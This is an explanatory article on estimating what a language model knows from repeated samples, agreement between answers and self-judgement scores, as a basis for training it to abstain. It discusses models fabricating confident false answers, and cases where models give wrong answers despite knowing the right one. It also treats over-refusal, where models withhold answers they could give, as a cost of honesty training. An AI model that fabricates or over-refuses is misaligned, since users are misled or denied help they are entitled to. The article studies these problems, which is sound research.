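# Using a language model's own answers to find what it knows before training it to be honest

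## What a model knows and what its own answers can show

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. This process does not require the finished sentence to be true, and models answer factual questions fluently whether or not their training gave them any basis for the answer. In one family of remedies, researchers ask a model the same question many times, or ask it to judge an answer it has just given, and use the results to estimate what it knows. They then train it to answer when it appears to know the answer and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

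Models learn most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, when developers train them to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with the responses the developers want. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of, for example, adding more questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

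A model can still give different answers to the same question. Software draws each token of an answer from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature close to zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time, while at 1 it picks each token as often as the model's probabilities imply. One answer drawn at random in this way is called a sample.

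### Knowing as a matter of degree

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Each reply was a fabrication, a false answer given as if it were fact. Most papers call this hallucination.

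A model can fabricate even if its training text contains no errors. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so if a person's birthday rarely appears in the text, the model can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

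A user who saw only the first date would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Seeing three different dates reveals the problem, which is the basic reason for asking more than once. But agreement between answers doesn't guarantee that they are right. In ten trials from the same paper, DeepSeek-V3 always counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

Instead of fabricating an answer, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" more widely, for any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful or ambiguous requests. It also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Such replies are awkward to grade. A model hedges more when it expresses doubt or withholds answers more often, whether or not the answers it doubts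 are wrong. For example, a model that added "I may be mistaken" to every reply would hedge constantly without helping users tell which answers were wrong.

The knowledge boundary is the divide between the questions a given model can answer reliably from its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the questions it cannot. How reliable the answers must be is a choice. A model that answers a question correctly on 6 tries in 10 has clearly learned something, since blind guessing at a name or a date would almost never succeed, but anyone who asks it once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) treats a fact as known when the probability of the right answer exceeds a threshold, which may be set anywhere above 0.5. By that definition, the model in this example knows the fact if the threshold is 0.55 but not if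 it is 0.7.

A model may also pass the threshold with one wording of a question and fail with another. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, puts such prompt-sensitive knowledge in its own category. Since nobody can try every wording, researchers can only approximate the model's true knowledge boundary. Ten samples are also so few that a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly will get 6 or more right about 38% of the time.

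Whether a model should answer when it has a 6 in 10 chance of being right depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Answering then earns $0.6 - 0.4c$ on average, which is positive only when $c$ is below 1.5. The cutoff for answering should therefore be higher for a question about a drug dosage than for one in a pub quiz. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this reasoning to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading off classification errors against the penalty for declining to classify.

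### Why the right training answer depends on the model

In his 2023 lecture *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model only on correct answers can make it fabricate more. According to The Decoder's report on the talk, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and outputs tokens.

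Suppose a human annotator, writing examples for fine-tuning, answers the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the model already knows this, the example teaches it to output what it knows. Now suppose the annotator gives "Solo" as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which the pretraining text never mentioned. The answer is correct, but the example can teach the model to produce a confident title when it has no basis for one. If the annotator instead writes "I don't know" for something the model could have answered, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows.

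So the same question and answer can be a good training example for one model and a harmful one for another. The annotator can't tell which, because they can check the facts but can't see what the model knows. Using a second model as the annotator doesn't help. Schulman expected small models trained on a bigger model's output, as Stanford's Alpaca was, to fabricate more, because they imitate answers from a model that knows more facts than they do.

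Leo Gao had made a more general version of the point in December 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning is training by imitation). Write $h$ for whatever the human demonstrator knew and the model does not. A model that imitates the human's text $x$ as well as it can will match

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

A model that samples from this distribution in effect guesses a value of $h$ and then writes as if it had observed that value. Readers can't tell from the text that the value was a guess. Where the model knows more than the human, it makes the opposite error and imitates the human's ignorance. The same model can make both errors, in different subjects.

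Soon after the lecture, Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, set out the argument at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). He limits it to questions that call on the model's internal knowledge, leaving aside tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When the model lacks the answer, supervised fine-tuning may make it memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. Or it may teach the model to make things up on new questions too. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in principle, since the model proposes its own answers and invented ones will mostly score badly. Goldberg also noted that under either kind of training the model may learn to say "I don't know" too often, a difficulty that recurs throughout later work.

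One reader objected in the comments under the post, citing an OpenAI paper that Schulman co-wrote on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper reported less fabrication after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after the further stage of reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and held only for the largest model. Neither comment tests the argument closely, because the paper's comparison does not separate training answers the model could support from those it could not.

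A second objection, which seems stronger, is that if fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, a new example may simply add the fact, much as pretraining would have done, and that pretraining does not teach models to lie. The first point is fair, and Goldberg's memorisation case already allows for it. The claim about pretraining fits badly with the birthday result above, which concerns models fresh from pretraining. Experiments that fine-tune models on unfamiliar facts directly address how much an unfamiliar answer teaches the fact and how much it teaches guessing.

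These objections don't remove the dependence on the model, since nobody disputes that different models know different things. Schulman also said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. If that is right, developers can measure what a model knows, which the annotator cannot see.

### One question through the whole procedure

The methods built on this idea differ in detail but share an outline. The Han Solo question illustrates it, here with invented figures. A researcher samples ten answers at a temperature of 1 from the starting model, meaning the model before any honesty training. Five answers are "Rogue One", a real Star Wars spin-off but the wrong one. Two are "Solo", and three are titles that do not exist.

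The researcher can now grade the samples against a reference answer, the answer taken as correct, and finds that 2 of the 10 are right. Without a reference answer, the researcher can still compare the samples with each other, and the largest group of matching answers contains only 5 of the 10. Both results suggest that the model's knowledge is weak here. If all ten answers had been "Rogue One", comparison would have counted the question as known, but grading would not.

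The researcher next labels the question. With a cutoff of one half, a result of 2 in 10 means the label is "unknown". The researcher then chooses a target, the response that training will push the model towards. The target could be "I don't know", or "Solo" with an expression of doubt. The researcher could also drop the question from the training set so that it doesn't teach the model to guess. After repeating this for thousands of questions, the researcher fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs of questions and targets, or uses the grades as scores in reinforcement learning.

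The test has to use new questions, because a model can memorise "I don't know" as the response to the Han Solo question without learning to recognise what else it doesn't know. The labels describe only the starting model, so a different model needs its own, and the same model may need new ones once training has changed what it can answer.

Perhaps the simplest published version is *R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023). They took one answer from the model for each training question and compared it with the reference answer. Before fine-tuning, they added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. In a variant that didn't need reference answers to sort the questions, they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers varied most.

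*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta applied the idea to a model it released. Meta's developers took snippets from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, and sampled the model's answers without showing it the snippet. Llama 3 then scored each answer for how informative it was and whether it was correct according to the snippet. When the answers to a question were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target. Since every question was about text from the pretraining data, these wrong answers show that a model may be unable to produce a fact even when the fact was in that data.

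### Coverage, risk and the cutoff

Judging the result takes two numbers. Out of $N$ test questions, let the model answer $A$ and abstain on the rest, and let $W$ of the answers be wrong. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{W}{A}.$$

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. However, its coverage is zero and its risk is undefined.

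Many systems give each answer a confidence score and abstain when the score is below a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises coverage and usually risk as well. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes the standard way to show this, which is to plot risk against coverage as the cutoff changes.

Suppose the starting model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and its samples already give a rough confidence score. It gets 36 right on the 40 questions where it is most confident, 18 on the next 30, and 6 on the last 30. The table shows the results of different ways of withholding answers. The last row describes a model that knows no more than the others but is better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

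| Behaviour | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Withholds half at random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Withholds the 30 least confident | 70 | 54 | 16 | 70% | 23% |
| Answers only the 40 most confident | 40 | 36 | 4 | 40% | 10% |
| Withholds 30 with better judgement | 70 | 58 | 12 | 70% | 17% |

Withholding half the answers at random cuts false answers from 40 to 20 without any judgement, which risk reveals by staying at 40%. But risk can also mislead. The model that answers only the 40 questions it is most confident about cuts false answers by nine tenths and lowers risk to 10%. It does this by applying a stricter cutoff to the same ordering that the starting model's samples already gave. It also loses 24 correct answers to over-refusal, which means abstaining on questions the model could have answered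 correctly.

The model in the last row gives three times as many false answers as that cautious model and has a higher risk, but it is the only one that separates right answers from wrong ones better than the starting model did. This improvement is visible only when two systems are compared at matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. At 70% coverage, the model in the last row has a risk of 17%, compared with 23% for the other. Some papers report results that allow this comparison; *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, gives risk at fixed coverages of 80% and 90%. Even at matched coverage, a lower risk may mean only that the model has become better at answering, so a fair test has to separate answering ability from distinguishing ability, the skill of withholding wrong answers and keeping right ones.

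A single sentence in the prompt can change how often a model abstains without adding any facts to the network. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varied the instructions given with each question, and the version that drew the most refusals told the model that it would rather say it did not know than risk a wrong answer.

Published scores need the same care, because not all of them measure risk. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered 22% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about 10%. Its risk would then be 22 out of 90, or about 24%, leaving partial answers aside. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" instead divides wrong answers by all responses that were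 not correct, including abstentions, which gives about 69% for the same results. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it seldom gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. But the rate does not measure how often it abstained on questions it could have answered correctly.

A model may fabricate less after honesty training for at least two reasons. It may have become better at telling which of its answers are wrong, or it may be applying the judgement it already had with a stricter cutoff. We can't distinguish between these explanations just by counting false answers.

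## Sorting questions by sampling the model many times

Honesty training usually starts by labeling each training question "known" or "unknown". To produce the labels, researchers can sample many answers to each question from the model, then either grade them against a reference answer or measure how much they agree. Both methods only estimate which questions the model knows the answer to, and they tend to fail on different questions.

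### Grading samples against a reference answer

In the main version of R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues graded one answer per question. A single grade can't separate a question the model always gets right from one it happened to get right this time. With ten or more samples, a researcher can estimate how often the model is right and use more than two labels. In *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026), a question counts as "missing" knowledge if at most 20% of the samples are right, and as "confused" knowledge if between 20% and 80% are. With only ten samples, some questions will still end up in the wrong category by chance.

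Other rules depend mainly on whether any sample is right. *FAITH* (2026) uses a statistical argument to choose the number of samples. If a model had at least a 50% chance of answering correctly, six samples would all be wrong at most 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$). Six failures are therefore good evidence that the chance is below 50%, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned nothing, since a model with a 20% chance fails all six times about a quarter of the time.

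In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) required far more failures, treating a training question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. They then replaced the reference answers to those questions with "I don't know" and used the data to fine-tune models for comparison with their own method.

All of these rules need a reference answer for every question. Meta's 2024 procedure for Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, takes its references from the pretraining text, so nobody has to write them. Suppose a passage gives 1931 as the year a small town's bridge opened, and Llama 3 turns it into the question "When did the bridge open?" Without the passage, Llama 3 answers 1928, 1935 and 1940. It then uses the passage to grade all three answers as wrong but informative, because each gives a specific year. An answer like "some time in the last century" would be much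 less informative. Because the answers are informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training target.

The grade for informativeness matters because a vague reply, or one that already declines to answer, would also fail the test of correctness, even though it contains little or no fabrication to correct. Giving Llama 3 the passage makes it less circular to use the model as its own grader, since it only needs to compare two texts. But the grade may be wrong if the passage is wrong. Meta's developers acknowledged that pretraining text contains errors and contradictions, and they added a small set of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

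### How the number of samples moves the boundary

If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ independent samples include no correct answer is $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for the six samples in *FAITH*, for ten samples, and for the 256 that Wei and colleagues used.

| Chance of a right answer | None right in 6 | None right in 10 | None right in 256 |
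|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 26% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 74% | 60% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 94% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 77% |

If a model gets a question right 5% of the time, ten samples will include no right answer about 60% of the time. A rule that counts a question as known when any of ten samples is right will therefore label this one more or less by chance. With 256 samples, at least one will almost certainly be right, so the question will count as known. The label is then stable, but a user who asks the question would still get a wrong answer 95% of the time.

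The two sample sizes draw the line between known and unknown questions in different places. The 256-sample rule marks a question as unknown only when the model almost never produces the right answer. This protects against over-refusal, but many questions the model usually gets wrong still count as known. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is reliable needs a cutoff on the share of right answers, regardless of the number of samples.

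These probabilities also depend on the sampling settings. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, which means the model samples only from the most probable next tokens, added in order until their combined probability reaches 90%. If the answer is a single token, and the model gives a wrong token 95% probability and the right one 5%, the wrong token alone exceeds that limit. The right one is then discarded and will never appear, however many samples are drawn. At a temperature of 1 without top-p, it would appear about 13 times in 256 samples.

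Even many failures do not prove that the model has stored nothing about the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 to each of about 1,700 questions on facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates and scored each one with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

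For training a model to abstain, "unknown" still seems to be the right label for these questions, because a user who asks one will get a wrong answer. But the result suggests that the model could answer some of them if researchers found a better way to draw out what it has stored.

### Measuring agreement without a reference answer

The second kind of rule needs no reference answer to sort the questions. In R-Tuning-U, the variant of R-Tuning that works this way, Zhang and colleagues took the ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and computed their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread:

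$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q).$$

Here $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of the samples that give answer $a_j$ to question $q$. Suppose six samples give one answer, three give another and one gives a third. Then

$$u = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

The value ranges from 0, when all ten answers are identical, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all ten are different. Identical answers give 0 even when they are wrong.

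Zhang and colleagues marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure, so a question's label depends on the other questions in the dataset as well as on the model. If a model reliably knows 90% of the answers, at least 40% of the dataset will be known questions marked unsure. If it knows only 10%, at least 40% will be unknown questions marked sure.

A fixed cutoff avoids this problem. For invented sets of ten samples, the next table applies three rules: at least half of the samples are right, at least one is right, and the entropy is no higher than 1.

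| Ten samples | Entropy | Half right | Any right | Entropy up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same, right | 0 | known | known | known |
| 6 right, 3 and 1 wrong | 0.90 | known | known | known |
| 3 right, 6 and 1 wrong | 0.90 | unknown | known | known |
| 1 right, 9 different wrong answers | 2.30 | unknown | known | unknown |
| All the same, wrong | 0 | unknown | unknown | known |
| All different, all wrong | 2.30 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

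The second and third rows have the same entropy because the formula ignores which answer is right. Different splits of the samples can also have nearly the same entropy. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a split of 45%, 45% and 10% with one of 60%, 20% and 20%. Both have an entropy of about 0.95 in the units used here, but in the first the model gives two answers equally often, while in the second it clearly favours one.

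To preserve this difference, Xiao and colleagues replaced the single number with a series of statistical tests. They sampled 100 answers to each question, spread over 20 paraphrases. The first test checks whether most responses are invalid, for example because the model refused, and the second checks whether the valid ones look like uniform guessing. The remaining tests check whether two or more answers share the lead or one is clearly ahead. They use the reference answer only after these tests, to divide the outcomes into correct and wrong. A clear lead for the right answer doesn't mean the model is reliable. If the right answer appears 50 times out of 100 and two wrong ones appear 30 and 20 times, the right answer passes the test for a clear lead, although the model is wrong half the time.

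### Grouping answers by meaning

The entropy calculation in R-Tuning-U counts two answers as different whenever their wording differs. This does little harm when the answers are single names or dates. But if ten samples express the same fact in ten different sentences, the entropy is 2.30, the same as if the model had made ten different guesses.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* the following year. They first group the answers by meaning and then compute the entropy over the groups. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, give the version that uses simple counts. If $M$ samples fall into groups $C_1, \dots, C_m$,

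$$SE(q) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|C_i|}{M}\,\ln\frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true the other must be too. A second language model, which is also given the question, judges whether they do. "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but the two match as answers to a question about France's capital. In one of Tjandra and colleagues' examples, Simple Simon meets a pie-man in one answer and a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox in another. The longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so they belong in separate groups.

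To make training labels, Tjandra and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. If the entropy was above a cutoff, they trained the model to answer "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they trained it on its own answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. Their training data contains no reference answers, unlike that of R-Tuning-U, which keeps them as targets.

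Tjandra and colleagues tried nine cutoffs between 0.25 and 2.25, a range that covers almost every possible meaning of "known". At 0.25, a question counts as known only if the model gives the same answer all ten times, because even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. At 2.25, a question counts as unknown only if all ten answers differ, because a single matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. They chose the cutoff that gave the best results on a separate set of questions with reference answers. Their method therefore needs no reference answers to label the training questions, but it does need some to set the cutoff.

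The quality of the grouping affected the trained model. Tjandra and colleagues scored models by their distance from one that answers every question correctly, so lower scores are better. Before training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.380 on questions that called for full-sentence answers. Training on labels from exact wording worsened the score to 0.521. Training on labels from semantic entropy improved it to 0.364 when the larger Llama 3 70B judged which answers matched, but worsened it to 0.411 when a smaller, older model was the judge. For answers of a few words, exact wording did almost as well as meaning (0.438 against 0.428), as one would expect when there are few ways to phrase an answer.

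### When every sample repeats the same error

Better grouping doesn't help when the samples agree on something false. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five samples repeat one wrong answer, so their semantic entropy is zero, the same as for five right answers. Tjandra and colleagues' method would then train the model to give the wrong answer. R-Tuning-U would train it to give the right answer followed by "I am sure", even though the model never gave that answer in ten attempts. Schulman warned that this kind of example could teach a model to guess.

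Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how these errors change with model size. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's answer at a temperature of zero and drew 15 more at 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. The answers would probably have agreed less often at a higher temperature, but models of all sizes were sampled at the same settings.

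Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy could separate wrong answers from right ones. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors show almost no variation by definition, while some right answers do vary. Methods that ask the model to judge its answer, or that read its internal activations, mostly did better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, but they also did worse on these than on errors that varied.

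Agreement between samples can also be partly a product of training. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied models after alignment training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. On 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, all ten samples fell into one group. A looser way of grouping answers raised the figure to 79%. These figures are not error rates, because they count unanimous answers whether they are right or wrong. They measure how often a rule based on agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones because the samples all agree.

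In Qwen3-14B, the share of questions with unanimous answers rose from 1.0% before alignment training to 28.5% after it. But the share was only 1.0% in an aligned version of Mistral-7B, so the effect depends heavily on the model and perhaps on the training recipe. Sampling an assistant may therefore produce very different labels from sampling the pretrained model behind it, even though both learned most of their facts in pretraining.

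These errors are easy to spot with a reference answer. *FAITH* combines the two kinds of rule and gives questions with unanimous wrong answers a separate label. Xiao and colleagues also categorize consistently wrong answers separately. Across nine models and four datasets, they found that models settled on one answer, right or wrong, more often than they split between several. They had converted the general-knowledge questions to multiple choice with three options, which may have made agreement more likely.

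The right training target for such a question is less clear. "I don't know" seems natural if the model never learned the fact, but some confident errors have another cause. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give false answers with high certainty even when they know the right one, and that some of these errors recur in different settings. *HACK* (2025) separates these errors from those due to missing knowledge. Training the model to abstain when it knows the answer would prevent some false answers, but it could also suppress correct answers that the model might give in other contexts.

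A second model may help find some of the errors when there is no reference answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. If two models disagree, at least one must be wrong. But if the second model knows more than the first, its answers don't show where the first model's knowledge ends.

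### Lucky guesses and grading mistakes

The simplest source of grading error is guessing. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random will be right a quarter of the time, so a rule based on one answer will count a quarter of the questions the model knows nothing about as known. Taking ten samples makes this worse if one right answer is enough, because random picks will include the right option 94% of the time. Requiring at least half of the ten to be right lowers the figure to about 8%. *Know More, Know Clearer* partly allows for guessing. It still counts a question as missing knowledge if the question exceeds the 20% limit by up to 10 points and the answers look random.

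These calculations assume that the model's guesses vary. If a model knows none of the answers and always picks option A, it will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and they will be the same ones in every sample. Repeated sampling can't reveal that these answers are guesses, but shuffling the options would.

The grader can also make mistakes. Exact text matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In *Inside-Out*, 64% of the questions had no exact match to the reference answer among their 1,000 samples, but only 56% had no correct answer at all. The difference presumably comes from reworded answers that the researchers' grader, a language model, accepted.

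Language models are more flexible graders, but under the 256-sample rule a single false acceptance is enough to make a question count as known. Suppose the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent. If all 256 answers to a question are wrong, it will accept at least one of them 92% of the time. Even a rate of 0.1% would mislabel 23% of such questions. In practice, samples often repeat the same wrong answer and the grader will tend to treat the copies alike, so fewer questions should be mislabeled. One grading mistake in 256 would barely affect the result of a rule based on the share of right answers.

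This problem barely shows in overall scores. When Wei and colleagues had three models grade the same answers on one benchmark, the untrained model's rate of false answers ranged only from 42.9% to 45.3%. A few grading mistakes can leave an average over many questions almost unchanged, but one mistake can make a label wrong when the label depends on a single accepted answer.

### Labels that change with training and wording

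A correct label may become wrong during training, because training changes what the model can answer. Wei and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they added their fixed labels to reinforcement learning. One version of the training rewarded right answers, penalised wrong ones and treated abstention as neutral. The other also rewarded abstention on questions that the 256-sample rule had marked as unknown. The labels lowered the average score across four benchmarks, measured as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Updating the labels during training would test this more directly.

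Labels can also change when only the prompt differs. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer. One used the answer's probability, another used the model's stated confidence score, and a third trained a classifier on the model's internal activations. The other three asked the model whether its answer was correct, asked whether it needed more information, or added "none of the above" to the options. They tested these methods on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. They then varied the prompts by inserting extra spaces, introducing typos, shuffling the options, or putting one solved example before the question.

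None of these changes should affect which facts a model has stored, but they did change the verdicts. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, shuffling the options changed the answer-probability method's verdict on 25% of the questions. Some of this instability came from the model itself. It chose the same answer for only 66% of even those questions that the method counted as known both times.

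The standard overall score can stay the same even when the verdicts on individual questions change. When the model judged its own answers, its score for detecting knowledge gaps was 0.50 on the original prompts and averaged 0.50 across the versions with spaces, typos or shuffled options. Yet shuffling the options changed the verdict on 37% of the questions. This is a serious problem for training data, because each question's label determines whether the model learns to answer it or to abstain.

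The methods also gave conflicting verdicts. Zhao and colleagues measured decision consistency, the share of questions on which two methods give the same verdict. For Mistral-7B, decision consistency between the stated-confidence method and the "none of the above" method was 54% on MMLU and only 7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

Two methods deciding by coin toss would agree about half the time, so agreement of 7% can't come from random noise. One method accepted most of the questions that the other rejected, probably because of a badly chosen cutoff. Zhao and colleagues set the cutoff for stated confidence automatically on a separate set of questions, and it was sometimes as high as 0.98, which rejected nearly everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepted nearly everything. When they replaced the extreme values with 0.5, the method's verdicts on HellaSwag became more stable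 under changes to the prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, its consistency after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still poor.

None of the six methods used repeated sampling, and all the questions were multiple choice, so these figures don't apply directly to the rules based on 10 or 256 open-ended answers. But drawing more samples from one prompt only measures how the model responds to that prompt. Spreading the samples over several wordings, as Xiao and colleagues did with their 20 paraphrases, makes the label depend less on any one wording.

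## Asking the model to judge its own answers

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted their training questions by drawing 170 answers to each one. They used ten different prompts, drawing one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at 0.5 with each prompt, which took more than 15 million runs of the model for the whole dataset. Asking the model whether an answer is right takes one short extra run, and reading its internal activations takes almost no extra computation. But either method is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as sampling does, or catches errors that sampling misses.

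### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The model first answers a question at a temperature of 1. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents the answer as a "proposed answer", and offers the options "True" and "False". The researchers don't let the model write its choice. They read the probability it gives to each option, and the probability of "True" is called P(True). If the model gives 60% to "True", 20% to "False" and the rest to other tokens, the usual calculation compares only the two options:

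$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75.$$

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that answers scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. That requires right answers to have higher scores than wrong ones, and AUROC measures how often they do.

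With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. This makes sense, since a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and worked mathematics. This version also saves much less computation, because it requires generating the five samples.

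Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had badly distorted the calibration of the models they tested, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three multiple-choice tests.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) needs an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, and called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question at a temperature of 1 and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained both together. For this question, the training loss is

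$$L = -20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the predicted P(IK). The loss is lowest when $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$, the share of samples that were right. P(IK) is therefore a learned shortcut to the result of sampling. The developers pay for the samples during training, and afterwards they get an estimate from a single reading of the question.

P(IK) also has the problems of sampling. Owain Evans, commenting on the work, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked numbers at random. Its P(IK) should then be about 0.75, even if it had no idea which numbers were composite.

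P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions but transferred much less reliably to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither version was trained on the last task.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
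| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The trivia-trained version gave low scores to almost every passage-completion question, including ones the model could answer. Training on four tasks fixed this, but on the maths problems it replaced mostly underconfident predictions with overconfident ones.

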